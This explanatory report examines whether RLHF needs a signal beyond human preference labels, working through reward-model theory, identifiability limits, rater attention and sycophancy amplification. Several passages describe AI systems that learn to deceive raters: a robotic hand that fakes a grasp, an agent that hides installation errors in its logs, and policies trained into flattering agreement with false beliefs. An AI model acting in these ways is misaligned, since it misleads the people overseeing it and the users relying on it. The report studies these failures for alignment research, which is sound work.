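# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a second training signal beyond human preference labels

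## How training on human preferences works, and what a second signal would be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs that the model has written for the same request and record which is better. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the separate model scores highly. The method is appealing because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Most providers of language models depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they run it.

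The standard form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. They labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper also found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in what it had learned about people's preferences, which bears directly on later disputes.

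Researchers have since disagreed about whether comparisons can ever be enough. Critics point out that a comparison records what looked better to a rater at the time. They argue that a model trained hard on these judgments will get better at looking good, but not necessarily at being right or useful. They propose adding another source of information, such as a test of whether the answer is correct. Defenders reply that better labels, tools that help raters and more careful optimisation can solve this problem.

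### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a false or abusive one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because pretraining teaches the model the statistics of text, while the user wants it to do a particular job. Often nobody can state the user's aim in a form that a computer could optimise, and the paper gives the example of a request for something funny.

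Developers usually start closing this gap with demonstrations. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for early chatbots. Imitation is limited by the skill of the people writing the answers, and writing answers takes more effort than comparing them.

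The next step is to collect comparisons. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and for each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, which records which of the two responses a person judged better. In an easy case from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the other suggests saying "you were busy". Most real pairs are closer, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

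A preference label also contains limited information. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one. Some interfaces let raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly discard this before training and keep only the choice.

### Turning choices into scores

Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually build it from the language model itself, replacing the final layer. To connect scores to choices they rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

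P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that raters prefer A. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, the gap between the scores has to be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For a 90% preference, the gap is about 2.2. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

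Zeng and colleagues show that the formula above follows exactly from a few assumptions about how raters choose. A rater perceives the value of each response as its true score plus some random error, and picks whichever response seems better. The errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Disagreement between raters then counts as noise around one shared scale, which is a strong assumption. A 70% preference could mean that everybody leans slightly toward A, or that seven people in ten firmly want A and the other three firmly want B, and the fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) objects that the majority wins under this treatment.

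The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would change none of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it would not change the best policy under the usual training objective either, so this ambiguity is harmless. Much of the theoretical dispute is about whether other ambiguities in the labels are equally harmless.

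The InstructGPT team trained reward models on preference labels from some of their contractors and tested them on labels from the rest. The models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not used in training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those whose labels were. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

### Optimising against the scores

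The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The model being trained is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm shifts probability toward responses that score well. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model replaces the human rater during this step, so nobody needs to look at the outputs being scored.

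If nothing restrains this process, the policy drifts into regions where the reward model's scores mean little. Casper and colleagues note that language models then often learn to output nonsense. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's probabilities move from those of the base policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training tries to maximise

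E[r] − (1/β) KL(policy ‖ base policy)

E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the base policy's probability for the same response, and average this over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the push toward high reward. (Much of the literature, including Rafailov's and Lambert's work, puts β in front of the penalty instead, so that a large β there means a gentle push.)

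This objective has an exact solution:

policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(β r(y))

In words, the best policy's probability for each response y is the base policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Real algorithms only approximate this policy, but it shows what training pushes toward. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, gives no others, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 4, it gives A about 97% of the time, and with β = 10, it gives B roughly once in 4,800 tries. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model, which is what developers want if the raters lean toward the truth.

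Under this formula, a response that the base policy would never give still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward, and a rare one needs a large reward to become common.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities relative to the base policy's, then trains the policy directly to predict which response people chose.

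### What counts as a second signal

In this report, a second signal means training information about good behaviour that does not come from human preference labels. Collecting ten times as many comparisons gives a better estimate of what raters approve of, but it is still approval data. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications also collect approval data. DPO and best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, are different ways of using preference labels, so neither adds a second signal.

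It is harder to say whether the KL penalty counts as a second signal. It keeps the policy close to a model that has learned from a great deal of text, which can limit the damage from a flawed reward. But it adds no new judgement of the outputs. If the base policy gives a true answer and a false answer the same probability, the penalty is the same for shifting probability toward either one by the same amount.

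Data can also look like preference labels without recording human preferences. Lambert describes building pairs for mathematics in which the chosen response has the right answer and the rejected one has a wrong answer. A reward model could train on these pairs exactly as it trains on human choices, but they count as a second signal because the information came from an answer key rather than a person's preference.

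Shapira and colleagues' discussion of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy) shows why the source of a reward matters. If a reward meant to track correctness favours agreement with the user, someone has specified the check badly and can fix it. But a reward model fitted to preference labels may favour agreement because the raters did, in which case fitting it more accurately would not help.

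The main candidates fall into four groups.

| Candidate | Where the information comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and pretraining text | What people wrote, as opposed to what they approved | Imitating answers written by experts |
| Checks of correctness or outcomes | A test, a proof checker, a known answer or a later result | Rewarding code that passes its unit tests |
| Written rules applied by an AI | A document of principles or a list of criteria | A model picks the answer that better follows a rule |
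| Measurements of the model itself | Internal activations or the model's own reports | A small classifier on the activations flags deception |

None of these is free of human judgement, since people write the unit tests and the rules. Casper and colleagues make the same point about AI feedback, which is labels or scores from a model, because that model learned from human data and people wrote its instructions. AI feedback can still differ from what people would say. Casper and colleagues cite two experiments in which humans disagreed with the AI's labels in up to 10% and up to 46% of cases. Some methods also share features of more than one group. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes its reward directly from the probabilities of individual tokens, without using written rules or prompting a model to judge quality.

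Some complaints about preference labels also apply to a second signal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotator responses express no real preference, and proposes using the consistency of a person's answers to identify those that do. It recommends that developers keep RLHF but check that the labels measure real preferences before deciding how to combine them. It calls for the same check on AI feedback based on written principles, and on any other method that takes human judgements as ground truth.

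The standard pipeline already includes the kind of signal in the first row of the table. Every chatbot trained with RLHF learned first from pretraining text and usually from demonstrations, and InstructGPT's training also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step. So nobody proposes to train a language model on preference labels alone. The disagreement is over what should be used to judge outputs once a developer has a capable base policy and starts training it toward higher reward.

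### What it would mean to need one

A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues is the standard statement of the view that better RLHF cannot solve all of RLHF's problems. They divide the problems into tractable ones, which improved methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which cannot be fully solved without a method other than RLHF. In one tractable case, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead, and the raters could not tell this from grasping. Showing them more of the scene could fix that. Casper and colleagues list raters' inability to judge performance on difficult tasks and models' ability to mislead raters as fundamental problems.

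Casper and colleagues describe the boundary between fundamental problems and other problems as soft. Not all of their fundamental problems are reasons to add a second signal, because some would remain even with one. For instance, a policy can fail in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct. A single reward function also cannot represent a society whose members want different things, which Casper and colleagues regard as a limit on AI alignment in general.

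People who say RLHF "needs" something more make three different claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The strictest version of the claim is that no quantity of preference labels would suffice. This is a question of identifiability, which means whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single answer. Casper and colleagues give an example. Actions of type A are worth 1, and the rater always recognises this. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher, even though the rater's own flawed valuations average 4 for B and 1 for A. More comparisons would only estimate the 60% more precisely. A mathematical result like this is only as relevant as its model of the rater is accurate, and it applies only to questions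 about which action is better. In this example, asking people how good each action is would recover the missing information, although Casper and colleagues warn that people give poorly calibrated scores.

A more practical claim is that today's systems do worse without a second signal. Experiments can settle this if they measure quality by something other than approval, though the answer may differ between tasks such as programming and giving advice. Current practice offers limited evidence for the claim. In Lambert's account of how training recipes developed, InstructGPT relied on demonstrations and preferences. Tülu 3, a model whose developers published their full recipe, used about a million preference pairs and then a short run of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which are computed by a check such as comparison with a known answer. DeepSeek-R1,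 a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on verifiable rewards and added preference reward models near the end. OpenAI has also blamed a lapse in its models' behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals, which implies that it used other signals as well.

These choices show that developers find the additional signals worth having, but they are weaker evidence that preference labels were inadequate for their intended purpose. The extra stage in Tülu 3 was meant to improve core skills such as mathematics while maintaining general performance, and a developer might prefer an answer key to a human rater for such problems simply because it is cheaper.

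The remaining claim is that labels may work well on ordinary requests but fail once the task exceeds what raters can judge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security flaws that a coding assistant had introduced. On this view, the need for a second signal depends on the task. Tools that help raters find errors let labels work on harder tasks, but reinforcement learning against human approval can have the opposite effect by teaching a policy to make its errors hard to spot.

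## Theory: what comparisons cannot reveal about the rater

Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question, A and B, and prefer A 70% of the time. This could happen because A is correct and most raters notice, or because B is correct but A is better written and most raters go by the writing. With 100 labels, a developer can estimate the preference rate to within about nine percentage points, and 10,000 more labels narrow this to about one point. But both explanations imply the same 70% rate, so a developer who considered them equally likely before seeing the labels would still consider them equally likely afterward.

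Suppose we also check once which answer is correct, for example by consulting a reference work, and the check is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct. A result favouring B has a 90% chance if B is correct and a 10% chance if A is, so it moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of B.

A second signal helps only if its errors differ from the raters' errors, even if it is 90% accurate. Suppose an AI judge always picks the better-written answer, and that answer is correct on 90% of questions. The judge is then right 90% of the time, but it picks A in both worlds, so its verdict leaves the odds even. The same applies to a third signal. Another independent check that agrees with the first moves the odds to 81 to 1, while one that repeats the first check's mistakes leaves them at 9 to 1.

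Hiring more raters runs into the same limit. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives one label from each of M sources in each of K rounds. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from an ideal judge's by a total of up to ω over all rounds. They prove that the learner's worst-case total shortfall against the best policy is at least on the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω. Adding sources reduces √(K/M), which comes from chance variation in the labels, but not ω. Ignoring constants, going from 4 sources to 100 over 10,000 rounds cuts √(K/M) from 50 to 10. If every source is off by 20 percentage points in every round, ω is 2,000 in both cases. The worst case includes sources that all err in the same direction, and a learner whose raters had opposite biases would do better.

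### Separating what people want from how well they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the most general version of the problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Choosing between two answers is a kind of behaviour, so the argument covers preference labels.

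In the example above, the raters might want correct answers and recognise them, or want correct answers but be misled by good prose. They might also want good prose and care little about correctness. They could even want wrong answers and be bad at finding them.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless, or that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify the strength of each bias. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely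 lengthens the program, so preferring the simplest explanation does not distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. An observer who picks the wrong reward and acts on it risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

The claims about simplicity are less certain than the one-line proof. They depend on the choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that realistic explanations are complex, such as that people disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as rational.

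*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares it with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if both make identical predictions. Preferences are different because an AI acts on them, so a model that predicts every label perfectly can still pursue the wrong goal.

This theorem is a weak argument for a second signal, though. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by shared "normative assumptions" that nobody could learn from observation alone. So labels are uninformative only to an observer who assumes nothing about the rater, and RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. The same limit applies to some second signals, such as demonstrations, which are also behaviour. An observer who assumes nothing about people would learn no more about their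 goals from demonstrations than from labels. The more useful results start from a specific assumption about raters and show what happens if it is slightly wrong.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, exact preference rates are enough to determine the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) changes only the assumption that raters see everything. In its model, the rater sees an incomplete record, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the average values under that belief.

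The main example from Lang and colleagues is an AI agent that installs graphics software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −4, a failed installation with a hidden error −5, and an untouched system 0. When the rater sees a log without errors, they think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install the software, so they value the log at −1. Hiding the error looks better by 3 but is actually worse by 1, and standard RLHF will teach the agent to hide it. Hiding the error looks worse than showing it only when the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 80% likely. In experiments with a simulated rater, the agent stopped hiding errors exactly at the threshold predicted by the theory.

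A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In another example, the agent installs a software library whose default log is empty if all goes well. A rater who takes an empty log as a sign that the agent skipped the step will reward the agent for producing a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever the policies that look best are not the ones that are truly best. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. The gap J_obs − J equals the rater's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from a truly best policy to a best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap widens, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. They call a rise in overestimation that makes the policy look better *deceptive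 inflation*, and a fall in underestimation that comes with a loss of true value *overjustification*, as with the unwanted log.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, and a fixed record for each situation, but it does not assume that the agent intends anything. It also covers DPO, which learns from the same labels. The result depends on raters not knowing the policy. If they knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

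### Raters who do not look closely

A rater can also see the whole output and miss the part that matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls such a comparison "hard because hidden" and distinguishes it from one that is "hard because close", where the outputs are similar in quality. Both produce a preference rate near 50%, and a standard reward model treats both as a small difference in quality.

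Xing's model of the rater is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d + a × Δ

Here p is the probability that the rater prefers A to B, and Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought. The attention multiplier a, which cannot be negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. (Xing writes it as β.) The default d covers everything else that pulls the rater toward one answer, such as its position or format. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case where d is 0 and a is 1. For a 70% preference the left side is about 0.85, and many combinations produce this number:

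| What is going on | Default d | Attention a | True difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and the rater notices | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| A is far better but the rater barely notices | 0 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| A is worse but looks better | 1.85 | 1 | −1 |

Proposition 3 of Xing's paper generalises the table. For any combination of preference rates, answer values and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the rates exactly, and subtracting a × Δ from the left side of the equation gives those defaults. If the model has no defaults, the labels show which answer in each pair is better, but still not by how much.

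The result is this strong only because it allows every pair to have its own default, with no pattern across pairs. A developer who could justify a stricter assumption, such as that raters give the same bonus for length everywhere, would have far fewer explanations to choose from. The proposition also concerns "passive" comparisons, which the developer collects without designing the pairs. Showing the same pair in both orders would measure the effect of position, and rewriting B to be as fluent as A would help distinguish the two worlds at the start of this section. If the raters then switched to B, the developer would have learned from labels alone that the writing had driven their choice. But if the raters could not judge correctness at all, they would split evenly between A and the rewritten B.

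Low attention raises the number of labels needed, even when labels can in principle answer the question. Suppose there are no defaults, the developer knows the level of attention, and the only question is which of two answers is better. To keep the chance of error at 10% or less, Xing's bound requires at least 256 labels when the attention multiplier times the true difference is 0.1, and at least 25,600 when it is 0.01, so for the same true difference, a tenfold drop in attention multiplies this minimum by a hundred.

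Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even when most raters are right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. This failure comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and a developer could avoid it by looking at the majority preference for each pair.

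Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. If each model had a single underlying score, the left side of the formula would add up to zero around any loop of models. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could represent it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. Xing warns that pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern. The effect was also small: the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Even a result at chance level would not have shown that the raters were unbiased, because the effect of a consistent liking for a certain format adds up to zero around every loop.

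### Modelling the rater

Lang and colleagues show that better assumptions about raters do not always solve the problem. Even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes on seeing each record, the labels may not determine the value of every outcome. They do in the example of the unwanted log, but not in the example of the hidden errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater considers these two cases equally likely and values the log at 5. Both cases could be worth 5, or the installation without suppression could be worth 0 and the one with it 10. Both pairs of values average 5, so the labels cannot rule out the reward that favours suppression.

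In four small settings with a simulated rater, standard RLHF missed the best policy every time. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, although the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. When the labels leave no ambiguity, the developer does not need to know the beliefs perfectly, because small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

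No one can realistically write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. In one of its examples, a rater scores four pieces of code, missing a security flaw in one and noticing no flaws in the other three. The scores contain no information about how much the rater dislikes security flaws, and a reward function that favors them fits the data perfectly.

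Adding an example in which the rater does spot a flaw solves the problem. If the rater gives −8 to valid code with a visible flaw and 2 to the valid code with the missed flaw, a developer who knows what the rater noticed can work out that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the second score to −8. The developer has then recovered what the rater wants, even though the rater is still wrong about the second piece of code. Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the rater's beliefs about the examples shown, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Their main results assume that raters give exact scores rather than comparisons.

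To make this correction, the developer had to know that the code contained a flaw and that the rater had missed it, and neither fact was in the scores. Lang and Forré suggest getting such knowledge from a large AI model. The model's internal activations would supply the features, and a prompt or further training would make the model represent each example as a typical human evaluator would understand it. They show that the developer's features need not match the rater's exactly, as long as a linear map can translate them into the rater's features and beliefs. They call simulating the rater's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it.

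*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims that it is enough to know where raters are unreliable, without knowing what they believe. Raters are biased by an amount ε on a fraction α of contexts, and an "oracle" flags those contexts. Without the flag, the loss after n queries is at least (γ/4)exp(−nακ), where γ is the value at stake and κ is about 8ε². With the flag, ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries bring the loss down to a target η. Both bounds imply a number of queries proportional to 1/(αε²), so they show no saving from the flag. For example, if α is 1%, ε is 0.1 and the target is a hundredth of the stake, a learner needs at least about 4,000 queries without the flag, and 23,000 are enough with it. (Gaikwad counts every context drawn as a query, and only about 230 of the 23,000 would need a label, so the flag might save labels, but the theorems do not prove this.) A more basic problem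 is that, on a literal reading, the two worlds the learner has to tell apart produce identical labels. In one, action 1 is better in the flagged contexts and raters favour the better action 60% of the time. In the other, action 0 is better and raters favour the better action 40% of the time. Raters therefore favour action 1 60% of the time in both worlds, and the flag cannot separate them. To do so, the developer would also have to know which way the raters lean.

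Whether a model of the rater counts as a second signal depends on where it comes from. An assumption such as the Bradley-Terry formula adds no data, and if it is false, the labels may not show it. But if a developer estimates the raters' errors by having experts or software check a sample of the outputs, the estimate contains information about which outputs were good, so it is a second signal even if the developer uses it only to reinterpret the labels. The proposal by Lang and Forré also draws on a model's internal activations, one of the candidate signals in the earlier table. Response times, which Xing suggests using to tell close calls from inattention, are harder to classify because they record something about the rater without checking the output.

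Defenders of RLHF can reasonably answer that the missing information can come from other preference labels. A rater who sees the full installation record makes different errors from one who sees only the log. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive labels based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation. According to the theory, the added information must have different errors from the existing labels, and better-informed raters can supply it for any task where someone can judge the full record.

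### When the errors may not matter

A developer may not need to know the rater's true values exactly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the set of all rewards that fit the feedback. Extra feedback shrinks this set, but the set matters only if the rewards in it disagree about the task at hand. Uncertainty about how much raters dislike security flaws is harmless when the model is writing poems. Lazzati and Metelli propose measuring the problem by the largest loss the developer could suffer in the intended use, then choosing the option that minimizes that loss.

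For example, suppose the labels show that one way of installing software is worth 6 and another is worth between 0 and 10. A developer who picks the first can lose at most 4, if the second is worth 10, while one who picks the second can lose up to 6, if it is worth 0. The developer can therefore minimize the worst-case loss by picking the first, without a second signal. Standard reward learning instead picks an arbitrary reward consistent with the labels and treats it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli have so far built an algorithm only for the narrower task of judging how much better one policy is than another. They also accept that the worst case will sometimes be too bad to tolerate, in which case the developer must collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

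The bound of Shi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. As long as ω is smaller than √(K/M), chance variation in the labels does more harm than the raters' bias, and collecting more labels is a sensible response. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the two harms are equal when each source is off by an average of half a percentage point. The theory does not establish how large real raters' errors are, and the labels cannot reveal it either, since a consistent bias looks the same as a preference. To find out, a developer has to compare some of the labels with a judgement that does not share their errors. The comparison has to use outputs like those the trained policy will produce, because training against the labels can make a small bias much larger.

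## Theory: how optimisation enlarges a bias in the labels

Suppose a user states a false belief. The base policy agrees with it half the time and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, reinforcement learning on the same labels raises the rate of agreement to 62% when the optimisation strength β is 1, 88% when it is 4 and over 99% when it is 10.

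Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens in general. They assume unlimited preference labels and training that reaches the exact solution, policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(β r(y)).

### Which behaviours grow

Let g be any feature of a response. Here it is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of g is the base policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by its average of exp(βr). Subtracting the original average of g gives the covariance theorem:

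change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

Both terms on the right are computed over the base policy's responses. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it have larger weights exp(βr) on average. In the example at β = 4, agreeing answers have a weight of about 7.4 and correcting answers a weight of 1. The covariance is 1.6 and the average weight is 4.2, so agreement rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%. The theorem also applies to good behaviour. If raters had preferred correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to 12%.

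When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. At β = 1, this approximation gives 62.5% agreement, close to the exact 62.2%.

Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential weights depend heavily on the few highest-scoring responses. The following example adapts a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, using invented numbers. Every correcting answer scores 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that flatters the user and scores 5. Correction has the higher average score, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 50% to 40%. At β = 2 it rises to 97%, nearly all of it from the rare flattering answers. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after training at β = 0.5 would have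 seen an improvement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from reward errors among the highest-scoring responses, and that these errors can look harmless until the policy has moved far from the base policy.

The result also depends on the base policy, because training multiplies its odds of agreement by the ratio of the average weights, whatever those odds were. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy which almost never endorses the false belief leaves little to amplify, but this protection weakens as β rises. With the same reward gap of 0.5, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time after training at β = 4 and 60% at β = 10. The base policy's habits can also persist when they should not. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this problem, which in extreme cases discards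 minority preferences altogether. If the base policy gives one of two answers 99% of the time and raters are evenly split between them, the trained policy still gives that answer 99% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for best-of-N sampling, in which the weights depend on a response's rank among the base policy's responses instead of its score. In the simplified example, the model corrects the user only if all N drafts do, so with N = 4 it agrees 94% of the time. Because only rank matters, a reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.5.

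### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias on pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, because only these pairs show how raters weigh agreement against correction. For each pair, they convert the share p of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the fitted difference in reward on each pair equals the log-odds, so the average log-odds equals the mean difference in reward. A rater bias toward agreement on this measure therefore becomes a reward for agreement.

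Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not favour it on average, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that raters pick them only once in 200 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement 56% of the time overall, but its mean reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correction, so light training reduces agreement.

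The Bradley-Terry formula may also describe the raters inaccurately, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this flips the sign of the gap. They prove that the sign is still right if the bias is large compared with the error of the fit. For instance, if all the preference rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted rates are off by two percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough, and the example's 0.49 is well above that.

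Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as with feedback buttons in a chat application. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can also bias many raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether raters agree with one another will not remove the bias.

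### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive reward gaps are by taking questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences.

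Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, regardless of their size. On most prompts the bias went the other way, and there the theory predicts that training would make the model correct the user more often. Shapira and colleagues confirmed both directions with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before it, but they compared only one pair of models and did not vary β.

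An average can therefore hide the problem. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.5 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.5 on the other 65%, and the base policy agrees half the time on all of them. At β = 4, agreement rises from 50% to 88% on the 35% of prompts where the reward is wrong, even though overall agreement falls from 50% to 39%.

The measured share is also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of response by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to the resulting difference in tone. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the user guesses the assistant's favourite colour, so there is no false belief to correct. The reward models are small public ones, while companies often use larger private ones.

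### When a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty for giving a response more often is larger if the response was rarer under the base policy. Always giving an answer that the base policy gave half the time has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, while always giving one that it gave once in a million times has a divergence of 13.8. The penalty therefore prevents strange outputs much more effectively than common mistakes, which can include agreeing with a false belief.

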